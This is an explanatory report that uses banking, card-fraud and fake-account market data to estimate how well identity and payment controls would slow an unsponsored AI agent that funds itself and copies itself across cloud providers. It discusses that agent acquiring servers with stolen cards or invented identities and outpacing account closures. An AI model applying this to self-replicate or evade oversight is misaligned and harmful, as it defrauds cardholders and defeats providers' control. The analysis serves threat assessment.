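# How well identity and payment controls stop criminals, and what that implies for AI agents

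## What the controls guard, and how their effect can be measured

Identity and payment controls are the checks that banks, card companies and online businesses use to find out who a customer is and whether their payment is valid. The best known is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business establishes a customer's identity before serving them. Banks have the longest experience with it. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and later laws require banks to identify their customers, examine risky ones more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Online shops and cloud computing companies (which rent out computers over the internet) run lighter checks, such as sending a code to a phone or making a small test charge on a card.

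Criminals adapt to these checks, and the checks are expensive. According to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), US regulators left bank reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, some of whom split their transactions to avoid the requirement that banks report those above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, but that figure doesn't measure how much the checks hinder criminals.

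Identity and payment controls now also matter for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that take actions by themselves, such as browsing, writing code and calling other services. Agents normally run for a person or company that supplies the accounts and pays the bills. An unsponsored agent would run without such a person or company. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an unsponsored agent that earns its own money, copies itself between cloud companies and adapts when platforms change their rules, though they acknowledge that no complete example exists yet. Because there is no record of such agents, the nearest evidence comes from human criminals, who have tried for decades to get accounts and payments past the same checks without revealing who they are.

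### The chain from identity to income

Anyone who wants to run software on rented computers needs an identity, an account, a payment, a server that stays on, and income to pay the next bill. Different parties guard different requirements, and some requirements are better guarded than others.

Banks do the strictest identity checks. Under the federal rule published in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a bank must obtain at least a name, an address and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. When someone opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is the individual who opens it, according to the copy of the regulation at BankersOnline, a trade site. Under FFIEC's guidance for examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, when a person opens an account as an agent for someone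 else, the bank must identify the person being represented. Legal systems do not recognise software as an independent legal actor, so on a plain reading an AI program can hold a bank account only through a human or a company whose details go on file. An AI agent without such a sponsor would have to use somebody else's details or invent some.

Cloud companies ask for less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks new customers for an email address, contact details, a valid payment method and a billing address, according to its sign-up instructions. Customers must also enter a code sent to their phone and sometimes solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that separates humans from programs). The steps don't include showing an identity document, though some accounts in India must complete further verification. Activation typically takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. Egan and Heim noted in October 2023 that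 US cloud providers did not have to actively verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

Much of the identity check therefore happens at payment. AWS places a small hold on the card, and the billing address must match the one the customer's bank has on file. Google Cloud's *Free cloud features and trial offer* states that the company uses the card or other payment method to verify the customer's identity. The cloud company relies on checks the bank has already done. This is cheap and fairly sensible, but someone who pays with a stolen card is using the cardholder's identity as well as their money.

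Once the server is running, the company that owns it controls access. Egan and Heim note that a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can restrict or cut off access at any time, whereas a seller cannot call back an exported chip. Providers also limit how much they give new customers, whom they have barely checked. Google Cloud gives trial users $300 of credit for 90 days and warns that it may limit their access to some products to prevent abuse. The stricter KYC scheme that Egan and Heim propose for cloud companies would add little here, because it would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which they put at about $50 million. A single agent renting an ordinary server would fall far below that. They do mention agents in a footnote, imagining a model that seeks out more computing like a computer worm, and they recommend that providers make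 sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

Qu and colleagues say an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs for running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed or repeated work. Their evidence on revenue is thin. They cite one builder's own report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, and a developer's figure of roughly one dollar an hour to run a cheap model. At that price, a week of continuous running costs $168, close to the $200 earned, but the two figures come from different systems and nobody audited either. But on a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, the leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time, a result that newer models may well have passed. The controls on this income belong to the marketplaces that suspend sellers and the banks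 that receive the money.

Legitimate agents must pass the same identity and payment controls, and proposals for helping them still tie each agent to a person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) discusses the "cold start" problem, in which an agent arrives at a service where it has no account or payment relationship. One protocol addresses this by having the agent present a single digital token containing verified identity claims and payment information. The identity claims come from a "Know Your Agent" process modelled on KYC. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) breaks Know Your Agent into five checks, one of which establishes who operates the agent and what legal person is ultimately behind it. A sponsored agent can pass that check, but a better identity system of this kind would raise the barrier for an unsponsored one.

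Cryptocurrency is the obvious way for an agent to avoid the banks. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues for it on the ground that agents have no legal status and cannot obtain government identification, while anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can join a blockchain and transact. It calls the conventional barriers "insurmountable". That is true for an agent seeking lawful access in its own name, but an agent might still get an account unlawfully, as some fraudsters do under invented names. A November 2024 threat model from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, takes the opposite view. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying on their own, even to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. Qu and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that central control by cloud providers, platforms and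 governments affects how common such agents become but cannot rule them out.

If Qu and colleagues are right, the useful measure is the share of unsponsored agents' attempts that the controls stop. Asking only whether the controls stop such an agent is close to useless, because the answer is "no" both for a control that stops 99 attempts in 100 and for one that stops 1 in 100. Nobody has yet observed an unsponsored agent, so the share has to be estimated from some other group.

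### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their results can be used to predict it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. In the standard example, from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year, the members' private estimates of how long a finished draft would take ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams at the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert ranked his own team slightly below average, and the team took eight more years to finish the book.

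The members had forecast from their own plan and progress, which Kahneman calls the inside view. The expert's figures gave the outside view and with it a baseline prediction, the best guess about a case when only its category is known. Details of the case should then move the estimate up or down. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) connects the inside view to decision makers' general tendency to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A reader who reasons about AI agents only from their abilities is doing much the same. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this instance a fluke, and his general argument depends on choosing the reference class properly.

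That condition is hard to meet. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself shows which class is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. He partly resolves it by treating all probabilities as conditional, so that an event has a chance only given some description of it. He concedes that people must still decide which description to act on.

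A forecast of whether an unsponsored agent could open a cloud account depends on which group of applicants the agent is compared with. The group could be all applicants, most of whom are honest and pass, or it could be applicants who use details that are not their own, automated sign-ups, or perhaps professional fraud groups, if the agent is as persistent as they are. If, to use invented numbers, 95% of all applicants pass, 30% of professional fraudsters and 5% of amateurs, the forecast could be any of these figures, even if all three are accurate. A narrower group contains more similar cases but fewer of them, and the narrowest group, unsponsored agents, has no cases to count.

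*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that the reference class problem eases when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, because statistical tools can then reduce the error across the whole set. The problem remains unsolved for a single case. This is a reason to ask what a thousand attempts would yield rather than whether one agent would get through.

### Pass rate, cost and lifetime

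There are three measures of how much a control slows someone down. The pass rate is the share of attempts that get through. The cost per usable account is the total spent on attempts divided by the number of accounts that work. Account lifetime is the time from an account's first use until the provider closes it. A document check at sign-up mainly lowers the pass rate, while monitoring after sign-up shortens account lifetime, so a provider can be poor at checking documents and good at monitoring, or the reverse.

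A simple formula connects the pass rate to the cost:

**cost per usable account = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate**

At $2 an attempt and a 10% pass rate, a hundred attempts cost $200 and produce ten accounts, or $20 per account. The dollar figures and rates here and in the rest of this section are illustrative. With the invented pass rates for the cloud applicant, an account costs $2.11, $6.67 or $40 at the same $2 an attempt, so the choice of reference class alone changes the price almost twentyfold. A stricter check raises the price most when the pass rate is already low. Cutting the pass rate from 90% to 80% adds 28 cents to the price of an account, while cutting it from 10% to 5% adds $20.

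The formula treats the cost per attempt and the pass rate as fixed. But a provider may learn from failed attempts and reject later ones more often, or the applicant may learn and pass more often, so a pass rate measured over one month may not hold for the next.

Lifetime enters through a second formula, which queueing theorists know as Little's law:

**accounts held at one time = accounts opened per day × lifetime in days**

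Someone who opens 10 accounts a day, each lasting 7 days, has 70 by the seventh day. After that, 10 accounts close each day as 10 more open, so the total stays at 70. When lifetimes vary, the steady total is the number opened per day times the average lifetime.

Putting the two together gives the cost of keeping one account alive for one day, which is the cost per usable account divided by its lifetime. Here is what a fixed budget of $200 a day buys at $2 an attempt:

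| Pass rate | Lifetime | Cost per usable account | Accounts held | Cost per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 days | $2.22 | 630 | $0.32 |
| 10% | 7 days | $20 | 70 | $2.86 |
| 5% | 7 days | $40 | 35 | $5.71 |
| 10% | 3.5 days | $20 | 35 | $5.71 |

Halving how long fake accounts survive hurts criminals as much as halving the share of fake sign-ups that get through. A study that reports only how many fake sign-ups a provider blocked therefore measures at best one of these two effects.

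The daily cost also belongs in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, which doesn't list replacing closed accounts as a separate expense. Keeping one account at $2.86 a day would cost an agent $20 a week. The blog-writing agent earns $200 a week and spends $168 on a model at a dollar an hour, so the account would use up most of the remaining $32.

They write that a family of copies persists when new copies start faster than providers take old ones down. If each copy lasts 7 days on average, each must set up more than one working successor a week for the family to grow. Below that rate the family dies out, however many copies it began with. If a provider cuts the average lifetime to one day, each copy must set up more than one successor a day, and each successor has to pass the sign-up checks and be paid for.

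This arithmetic assumes that providers close accounts one at a time. Sometimes they use linked closure instead, closing a whole group of accounts because they share a trait or act alike. Someone with 70 accounts can then lose them all in an afternoon and, at 10 new accounts a day, needs a week to replace them.

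## Online card payments and what fraud loss rates measure

The cost formula requires a pass rate, which is a criminal's chance of success, but official figures on online card fraud measure how much money criminals take. Card payments seem like the best place to look for a pass rate because banks have recorded card fraud for decades, and cloud companies rely on the card check to establish who a new customer is. Following a single payment from start to finish shows why the two measures differ.

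### From card details to chargeback

An online purchase is a card-not-present payment, meaning the buyer pays with the card's details instead of the physical card. The buyer types in the card number, expiry date, a short security code and usually a billing address. Anyone who has these details can enter them, so they show only that the buyer has seen the card or a record of it.

The merchant usually gives the order a risk score, either with its own software or through the company that processes its payments. The score depends on things like the size of the order and how closely it resembles past fraud. The merchant can refuse a high-scoring order before the cardholder's bank knows about it.

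In the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the law then generally requires strong customer authentication (SCA), which means the payer must prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the code is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a code for a €20 purchase can't approve a €500 purchase somewhere else.

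The merchant's bank sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, that nobody has reported the card stolen, and that the payment fits the cardholder's habits. It approves or declines the payment within seconds. An approved payment settles over the next few days, when the money reaches the merchant's bank.

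A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until they read their statement. They can then dispute it, and the issuer can reverse it through a chargeback, usually weeks after the purchase. A payment can therefore pass every check when it is made and still be reversed later. By then the merchant has normally shipped the goods or provided the service, and a criminal who bought something to use immediately, such as computing time, has already used it.

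### Payments without strong authentication

EU rules let payment companies skip strong customer authentication (SCA) in some situations, mainly to keep small and routine payments quick. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), found that only 40% of electronic card payments in 2024 used SCA, or about 64% by value. Much of the rest consisted of contactless payments in shops.

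The most common exemption from SCA for online payments covers those that a payment company's own analysis finds to be low risk. A company with a low fraud rate can use it for remote payments of up to €500, and it accounted for 29% of remote card payments without SCA. Another 22% were payments that the merchant starts under an agreement the customer authenticated earlier. Payment companies reported a further 26% as falling outside the SCA rules, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to need investigating.

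Over 2024 as a whole, between 0.01% and 0.17% of the value of remote card payments without SCA was fraudulent, depending on the reason for skipping it. The rates for the second half of the year were:

| Reason for skipping SCA on a remote card payment | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Secure corporate payment system | 0.02% |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.02% |
| Low risk, according to the payment company's analysis | 0.08% |
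| Low value | 0.11% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Outside the rules, or other | 0.16% |

The EBA and ECB compare these rates with 0.033%, the rate for all card payments, and most of them are higher. But the 0.033% includes shop payments, where fraud is rare. The rate for all remote card payments, 0.091%, is a fairer comparison, and the rate under the low-risk exemption is about the same. That could mean the companies' risk analysis roughly makes up for the missing second factor. The result is still slightly disappointing, because companies chose these payments for looking safe.

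### Who bears the loss

A European payment company that uses an exemption takes on liability if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. But the EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with the share ranging from about 12% to more than 87% between countries. They suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers to bear the losses.

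In the United States, merchants bear most of the fraud losses on online payments. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports that merchants absorbed 65.1% of card-not-present fraud losses on debit cards from banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Across all types of fraud on those cards, merchants absorbed 49.9% of losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. The cardholders' share was under 1.8% in 2011.

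Who pays for fraud affects fraud statistics as well as fairness. Merchants who expect to pay for it have a strong reason to refuse suspicious orders, and banks have no record of orders that merchants refuse before requesting payment.

### The official loss rates

Card fraud in the EEA was 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024, or €1.3 billion. The rate for credit transfers, in which a customer instructs a bank to send money to another account, was 0.001%. The newest US figures are for 2023, and the newest full-year UK figures are for 2025. The UK figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiles from data its members submit.

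| Payments | Year | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers, EEA | 2024 | 0.001% |
| Card payments in person, EEA | 2024 | 0.007% |
| All card payments, EEA | 2024 | 0.033% |
| All card payments, UK | 2025 | 0.057% |
| Remote card payments, EEA | 2024 | 0.091% |
| Debit card payments, large US banks | 2023 | 0.176% |

The fraud rate by value was 33 times as high for cards as for credit transfers, but this ratio doesn't measure how much harder transfers are to abuse. The rate divides fraud by the total value of payments, and companies move very large sums by transfer. The average transfer in the EEA was €5,370, while the average card payment was around €36. Criminals took more in total through transfers, €2.5 billion, with an average of €2,155 per fraudulent transfer and €76 per fraudulent card payment. By number of payments, the gap was much smaller, with a fraud rate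 of 0.015% for cards and 0.002% for transfers.

The value of card fraud in the euro area fell slightly between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), which reports data from the Central Bank of Cyprus. Over the same period, the total value of fraudulent payments of all kinds rose 8% to €1.9 billion, while their number stayed roughly the same at about nine million.

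In the UK, criminals are making more fraudulent card payments and taking less each time. Remote purchase fraud, UK Finance's name for card-not-present fraud, cost £423.5 million in 2025, up 3%, while the number of cases rose 13% to about 3.2 million. The average case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits stronger authentication with lowering the average, but two-thirds of the fall had happened by 2020, when the average was about £187. The legal requirement for strong customer authentication (SCA) dates from that year, so it can't explain most of the fall, although some banks were already sending customers passcodes before then.

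In the US, the overall fraud loss rate on large banks' debit cards rose from 0.078% in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023. Card-not-present payments produced 54.3% of the losses in 2023 but made up a little under half of all debit spending, so their loss rate works out to roughly 0.2%.

### How much of the difference is due to SCA

In 2024, card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate without strong customer authentication (SCA) as with it. When the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. The EBA and ECB present this as evidence that SCA works. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) also concludes that SCA remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but adds that criminals increasingly target exempt payments or trick customers into approving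 fraudulent ones.

Payments with and without SCA also differ in other ways, though, because SCA isn't assigned at random. Payment companies tend to exempt payments they think are safe. This lowers the fraud rate among payments without SCA and makes SCA look less useful than it is.

Criminals' choices have the opposite effect, making SCA look more effective than it is. Suppose criminals make 90 fraudulent payments, split evenly between two halves of the market. One half then adopts SCA, and 15 of its 45 fraudulent payments move to the other. The half with SCA now has 30 fraudulent payments and the other has 60, so the fraud rate is twice as high without SCA even though the total is still 90. The Federal Reserve notes a similar shift in US card fraud, from shops to remote payments, after banks introduced chip cards.

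The comparison also mixes payments in shops with payments online. Contactless taps count as payments without SCA and have almost no fraud, while chip-and-PIN payments count as payments with it. The twofold difference is therefore a poor estimate of how asking for a second factor affects fraud in online payments, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Credit transfers with strong customer authentication (SCA) had a higher fraud rate than transfers without it. The EBA and ECB sensibly attribute this to banks requiring SCA for larger and riskier transfers and exempting others, such as those between a customer's own accounts. If this selection can reverse the expected difference for transfers, it can also inflate or shrink the difference for cards, but their report applies the argument only to transfers.

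The figures for payments abroad have a similar problem. The card fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the counterpart was outside the EEA than for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB link this to the absence of SCA requirements there, which is probably part of the reason. However, they also found that card payments to companies outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when the payer completed SCA. They suggest that poor cooperation between payment companies in different countries is another cause of cross-border fraud.

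A comparison with the United States, which has no general legal requirement for SCA, supports the same conclusion. A February 2026 analysis of debit card fraud in 2023 by the Kansas City Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, found US card-not-present fraud rates above Australia's 0.192% and around twice the EEA's 0.103% or more. The gap was much wider in shops, where the US rate was 0.051% or 0.142%, depending on the type of card network, and the EEA rate was 0.007%. Something other than online authentication must therefore explain a good part of the difference between the US and the EEA.

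The best evidence that SCA hinders criminals is probably the effort they put into getting around it. UK Finance reports that criminals commonly trick cardholders into giving up one-time passcodes. The European Payments Council, an association of payment companies, also found that criminals exploit legitimate authentication, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026). Few criminals would bother if a stolen card number worked just as well without the code. This suggests that SCA lowers the pass rate of stolen details, but it doesn't show by how much, or how much total fraud falls as a result.

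The EBA and ECB's full data begin in 2022, after SCA came into force, so they can't be used to compare fraud before and after it. A better test would compare similar payments just below and just above the €500 limit for the low-risk exemption, although criminals who know about the limit may keep their purchases below it.

### Why a loss rate hides the pass rate

Even a perfect estimate of SCA's effect on losses would leave the pass rate unknown. A loss rate combines how much criminals attempt with how often they succeed:

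**loss rate = (value of attempted fraud ÷ value of all payments) × pass rate by value**

The 0.033% for EEA cards fits many combinations. Criminals might attempt fraud worth 0.066% of all card payments and succeed half the time. They might equally attempt 0.33% and succeed a tenth of the time. If each attempt costs $2 and all attempts are the same size, a successful payment costs the criminal $4 in the first case and $20 in the second:

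| Attempted fraud as a share of all payments | Pass rate | Loss rate | Cost per successful payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066% | 50% | 0.033% | $4 |
| 0.33% | 10% | 0.033% | $20 |
| 3.3% | 1% | 0.033% | $200 |

A bank or merchant would lose the same amount in all three cases. For a person or AI agent trying to pay for a server with a stolen card, the difference between the top and bottom rows could determine whether the attempt was worth making.

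Changes in the loss rate over time are just as hard to interpret. The rate can fall because checks improve, criminals find a more profitable crime, or honest customers spend more. A low rate also doesn't mean that an individual criminal is unlikely to succeed. If very few people try to pay with stolen cards, the rate will be tiny even if nearly all of them succeed.

### What figures on prevented fraud can add

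UK Finance publishes the value of fraud that banks stopped as well as the value that got through. In 2025 its members prevented £1,333.3 million of card fraud and lost £594.9 million, so 31% of the £1,928.2 million attempted got through. In 2016, 39% got through.

The UK's loss rate fell from 0.084% of card spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025. Dividing each rate by that year's pass rate puts attempted fraud at about 0.22% of spending in 2016 and 0.18% in 2025. The loss rate therefore fell both because the pass rate fell by a fifth and because attempted fraud fell by about 15% relative to spending, two causes that can't be separated using the loss rate alone.

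The 31% is still an unreliable estimate of a criminal's pass rate. UK Finance collects its data from card issuers, merchants' banks and other financial companies, so it may leave out orders that merchants refuse on their own. In that case, the 31% is too high. It would be too low if banks recorded genuine payments they blocked by mistake as prevented fraud. Banks may also differ in how they count repeated attempts. If a criminal tries the same £200 purchase three times and the bank blocks it each time, the bank could record £200 or £600 of prevented fraud.

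A larger problem is that the 31% is a share of value, while a criminal's chances depend on the share of attempts that succeed. A bank facing 100 fraudulent payments could block ten of £1,000 and let through ninety of £50. It would prevent 69% of the fraud by value, the same as the UK's figure for cards in 2025, but 90% of the attempts would succeed. If it instead blocked ninety-five payments of £50 and let through five of £430, it would again prevent 69% by value, but only 5% of the attempts would succeed. At $2 an attempt, a successful payment would cost the criminal $2.22 on average in the first case and $40 in the second.

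UK Finance can't work out from its own counts what share of card fraud attempts fail, because it records a case only when someone loses money. Its members confirmed about 3.8 million cases of card fraud in 2025, but there is no matching count of failed attempts. Criminals who test stolen cards with tiny payments would further widen the gap between the share of fraud stopped by value and the share stopped by number.

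The value of prevented cheque fraud can vary widely from year to year. UK banks prevented £550.8 million in 2019, £12.3 million in 2023 and £107.4 million in 2025. Swings that large suggest that a few very large blocked cheques can dominate the total, though a change in how banks record them could also be responsible. Card payments are smaller and far more numerous, so their total is steadier, but the same problems could affect it.

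Security companies' figures on attempted fraud have their own weaknesses. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in UK Finance's publication that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. UK Finance's confirmed cases of authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, rose only 7%. If the two figures were comparable, they would imply that the success rate fell by about a third. But they cover different sets of institutions, and BioCatch's software may have become better at recognising scams, which would raise the number of detected attempts even if the actual number stayed the same.

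Calculating a proper pass rate would require a record of every payment request, including those that merchants and banks refused, and a reliable way to tell which requests were fraudulent. The second is harder to get, because a fraudulent payment that goes through usually leads to a chargeback, but a refused payment leaves no similar evidence of whether it was fraud. A bank could approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and count how many cardholders later dispute. The bank would lose some money to fraud, but it would also learn how many honest customers it turns away.

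A cheaper approach is to use recovered lists of stolen cards. In 2025 UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2,774,022 compromised card numbers to the banks that issued them. For each number, a bank could check how many times anyone had tried to use the card fraudulently before the list came back, and whether any attempt succeeded. This would give a pass rate per attempt and per card, and the per-card rate is closer to what a buyer of stolen cards cares about. This method would miss attempts that merchants refused, and the recovered cards might not be typical of stolen cards. But it would count the cards that nobody managed to use, which loss figures leave out.

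## What stolen cards and fake accounts cost

Banks seldom know how many fraudulent payments they refuse, but the prices criminals pay for stolen cards and ready-made accounts are indirect evidence of how hard the controls are to pass, because the buyer loses money when a card or account fails. Researchers collect these prices by monitoring underground sellers, buying from them, or analysing records leaked from their shops.

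### How a price can measure a control

When an online service makes its sign-up checks stricter, sellers of fake accounts have to spend more to make each usable one. Some sellers give up, so usable accounts become scarcer and more expensive. If sellers compete, the price should settle a little above their cost per usable account. The price also caps what the check costs other criminals, because nobody needs to spend $5 making an account that they can buy for $1.

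Unlike a fake account, which has already passed the sign-up checks when it is sold, a stolen card can still be declined by the bank. If banks decline more fraudulent payments, buyers make less from each stolen card and its price falls. A low card price can therefore mean that stolen cards are plentiful or that few of them work. Comparing the prices of different cards in the same shop helps distinguish these explanations, since buyers should pay more for cards they expect to work.

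The buyer's real cost for a usable stolen card or fake account is the price of each one bought divided by the share of purchases that work.

An advertised price can mislead if much of the stock never sells, if the shop refunds failures, or if sellers cheat. Prices also rise when more people want to buy, even if the control hasn't changed.

### Four years of sales at one card shop

*Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) analyses leaked records from an underground shop that sold stolen cards on behalf of the thieves. The shop made about $104 million in sales between January 2015 and January 2019. It listed more than 19 million cards, of which 97% were magnetic-stripe data, which criminals copy onto counterfeit cards to use in person, and the rest were card-not-present data.

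| | Magnetic-stripe data | Card-not-present data |
|---|---|---|
| Cards listed | 19 million | 448,000 |
| Share of stock sold | 40% | 83% |
| Median price paid | $13.91 | $12.61 |
| Median price in 2015 | $15.66 | $5.46 |
| Median price in 2018 | $12.75 | $14.55 |
| Average share of the price paid to the supplier | 55% | 81% |

Most of the magnetic-stripe stock never sold, even though prices started at 21 cents, so valuing the shop by its listings would greatly overestimate its business. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a security news site, reported a similar pattern in a leak from a large card shop, which had sold about 9.1 million of its more than 26 million cards for $126 million. The list prices of its stock came to about $414 million. Aliapoulios and colleagues don't name their shop, so it may be the same one, in which case the leak isn't independent evidence.

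Card-not-present data was scarce. The shop gave its suppliers a larger share of the price and still couldn't get enough, and the median price rose by 166% in three years. This suggests that online card details were harder to steal in bulk than magnetic-stripe data, at least for this shop's suppliers. But one supplier brought in almost 60% of the card-not-present revenue, so the price may have depended heavily on that person or group.

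### Refunds and the share of cards that worked

Buyers could pay the shop 50 cents to check whether a card was still valid, and the shop refunded some of the cards that failed. It refunded 25% of the magnetic-stripe cards it sold and 13% of the card-not-present cards. These refund rates don't measure how many cards failed, because about half of all sales were non-refundable and customers who claimed too many refunds lost the right to them. The share of new card-not-present stock that was refundable fell from 96% in 2015 to 17% in 2018. The shop's staff told customers they couldn't check these cards accurately.

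The records still allow a rough estimate of the price of a working card, because buyers checked every refundable card-not-present card they bought. About 168,000 of the 374,000 cards sold (45%) were refundable, and the shop refunded 49,500 of those (29%). If the other 71% worked, a buyer who couldn't get refunds paid about $18 per working card at the median price.

This estimate is uncertain because the same calculation for magnetic-stripe cards gives a failure rate of 47%, well above the 31% to 38% of refundable purchases that Aliapoulios and colleagues report as refunded. The check was also probably a small test payment, and a bank that approves one may still decline a purchase of several hundred dollars. The pass rate for real purchases was therefore probably lower than 71%.

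Asking prices for magnetic-stripe cards were higher in batches with a larger share of valid cards. Batches in which more than 95% of cards were valid had an average asking price of $56.75 a card, against $24.23 for batches with less than 40%. Per valid card, that is $57 to $60 in the best batches and more than $60 in the worst, so buyers paying the full asking price saved nothing by choosing the cheaper cards. The shop tested only 20 cards from each batch, so a reported 40% could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. For card-not-present data, prices for good and bad batches differed by less than a dollar, so those prices are poor evidence of which cards would work.

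### Which cards buyers preferred

Buyers preferred some banks' cards. They bought 32% of the magnetic-stripe cards from the ten US issuers on which they spent the most, all large national companies, compared with 53% from the next 104 issuers and 55% from smaller ones. They also paid more for cards from outside the top ten, a median of about $14 against $8. Within the top ten, the share sold ranged from 27% to 83%.

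Aliapoulios and colleagues infer that buyers thought the smaller banks had weaker fraud checks. That is plausible, but they couldn't test whether the buyers were right. Cards from the ten largest issuers also made up most of the US stock, and that larger supply could explain part of their lower price.

The introduction of chip cards in the United States is a cleaner test of a control. From October 2015, a merchant who swiped a chip card's magnetic stripe instead of reading the chip became liable for counterfeit fraud. Around that time, data stolen from chip cards sold for a median of $20.37, compared with $14.45 for data from chipless cards. In early 2016 the price of chip-card data fell to $9.76, and it stayed below the price of chipless-card data until the records end three years later. Buyers bought 35% of the chip-card data that arrived after the change and 84% of the chipless-card data.

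The chip therefore roughly halved the value of a stolen card, and the effect lasted. The shop's annual sales still rose from $24 million in 2016 to $33.5 million in 2018, because many merchants kept swiping cards and suppliers kept stealing the data.

Magnetic-stripe cards also lost value with age, falling from a median of $18.48 for new stock to $2.91 for cards at least 20 weeks old. The shop's staff attributed this to banks tracing fraud back to a breached merchant and flagging other cards used there. Card-not-present prices barely changed with age. All of these prices are historical and come from a shop that mainly sold US cards.

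### Accounts sold by the thousand

Fake accounts cost far less than stolen cards. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, for their paper *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*. The median price was 4 cents per account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand and those without one cost $30, so the email check added less than two cents per account.

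Twitter also made some applicants solve a CAPTCHA, and the sellers failed 92% of their attempts. At that rate, a seller needs about 12 attempts per account. If the account sells for 4 cents, each attempt can't cost much more than a third of a cent. So a check can stop more than nine in ten attempts and barely affect the price if attempts are almost free. The sellers also avoided the CAPTCHA altogether for about two-thirds of the accounts.

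Eight sellers also tried to cheat the researchers by supplying a total of 3,317 accounts that they had already delivered, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Sellers resold 6% of the accounts to other customers, typically within five days. An account that only the buyer controlled therefore effectively cost more than the advertised price.

At the end of the study, Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts that these 27 sellers had registered, including those they hadn't yet sold. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten sellers and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later they ordered another 6,879, of which 54% were already suspended on delivery. Advertised prices never rose noticeably.

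If a buyer paid 4 cents per account and got no replacements for those that didn't work, the cost per working account would have risen from about 4 cents to 40 cents and then fallen to 9 cents within two weeks. The advertised price alone would not have shown this change.

### Phone verification

Many services send a code to an applicant's phone because phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. The check works only if each number has limited uses. Google's *Verify your account* help page states that the company limits how many accounts people can create with each number. If a number costs 20 cents, the phone check adds 20 cents to the cost of each account when the number works for only one, but 4 cents when it works for five.

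In 2013, sellers advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months, at 8.5 to 50 cents each. All 2,217 accounts in the first round worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month, according to their slides. If that rate applied at every price, an account that survived the month would have cost between 27 cents and $1.56. The real range was probably narrower, because the more expensive accounts tended to be better.

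During the study, the price of these accounts fell by 30% to 40% because sellers had found a cheap supply of phone numbers, which undermined the check. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought a second round of accounts in April, the phone company behind 80% of the earlier accounts was behind only 12% of the new ones, so the fix was still working against its main target after about three months. But some of the new accounts came through phone services the researchers hadn't seen before, so sellers had already begun to find replacements. The researchers recommend that providers watch underground prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

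### What a verification costs now

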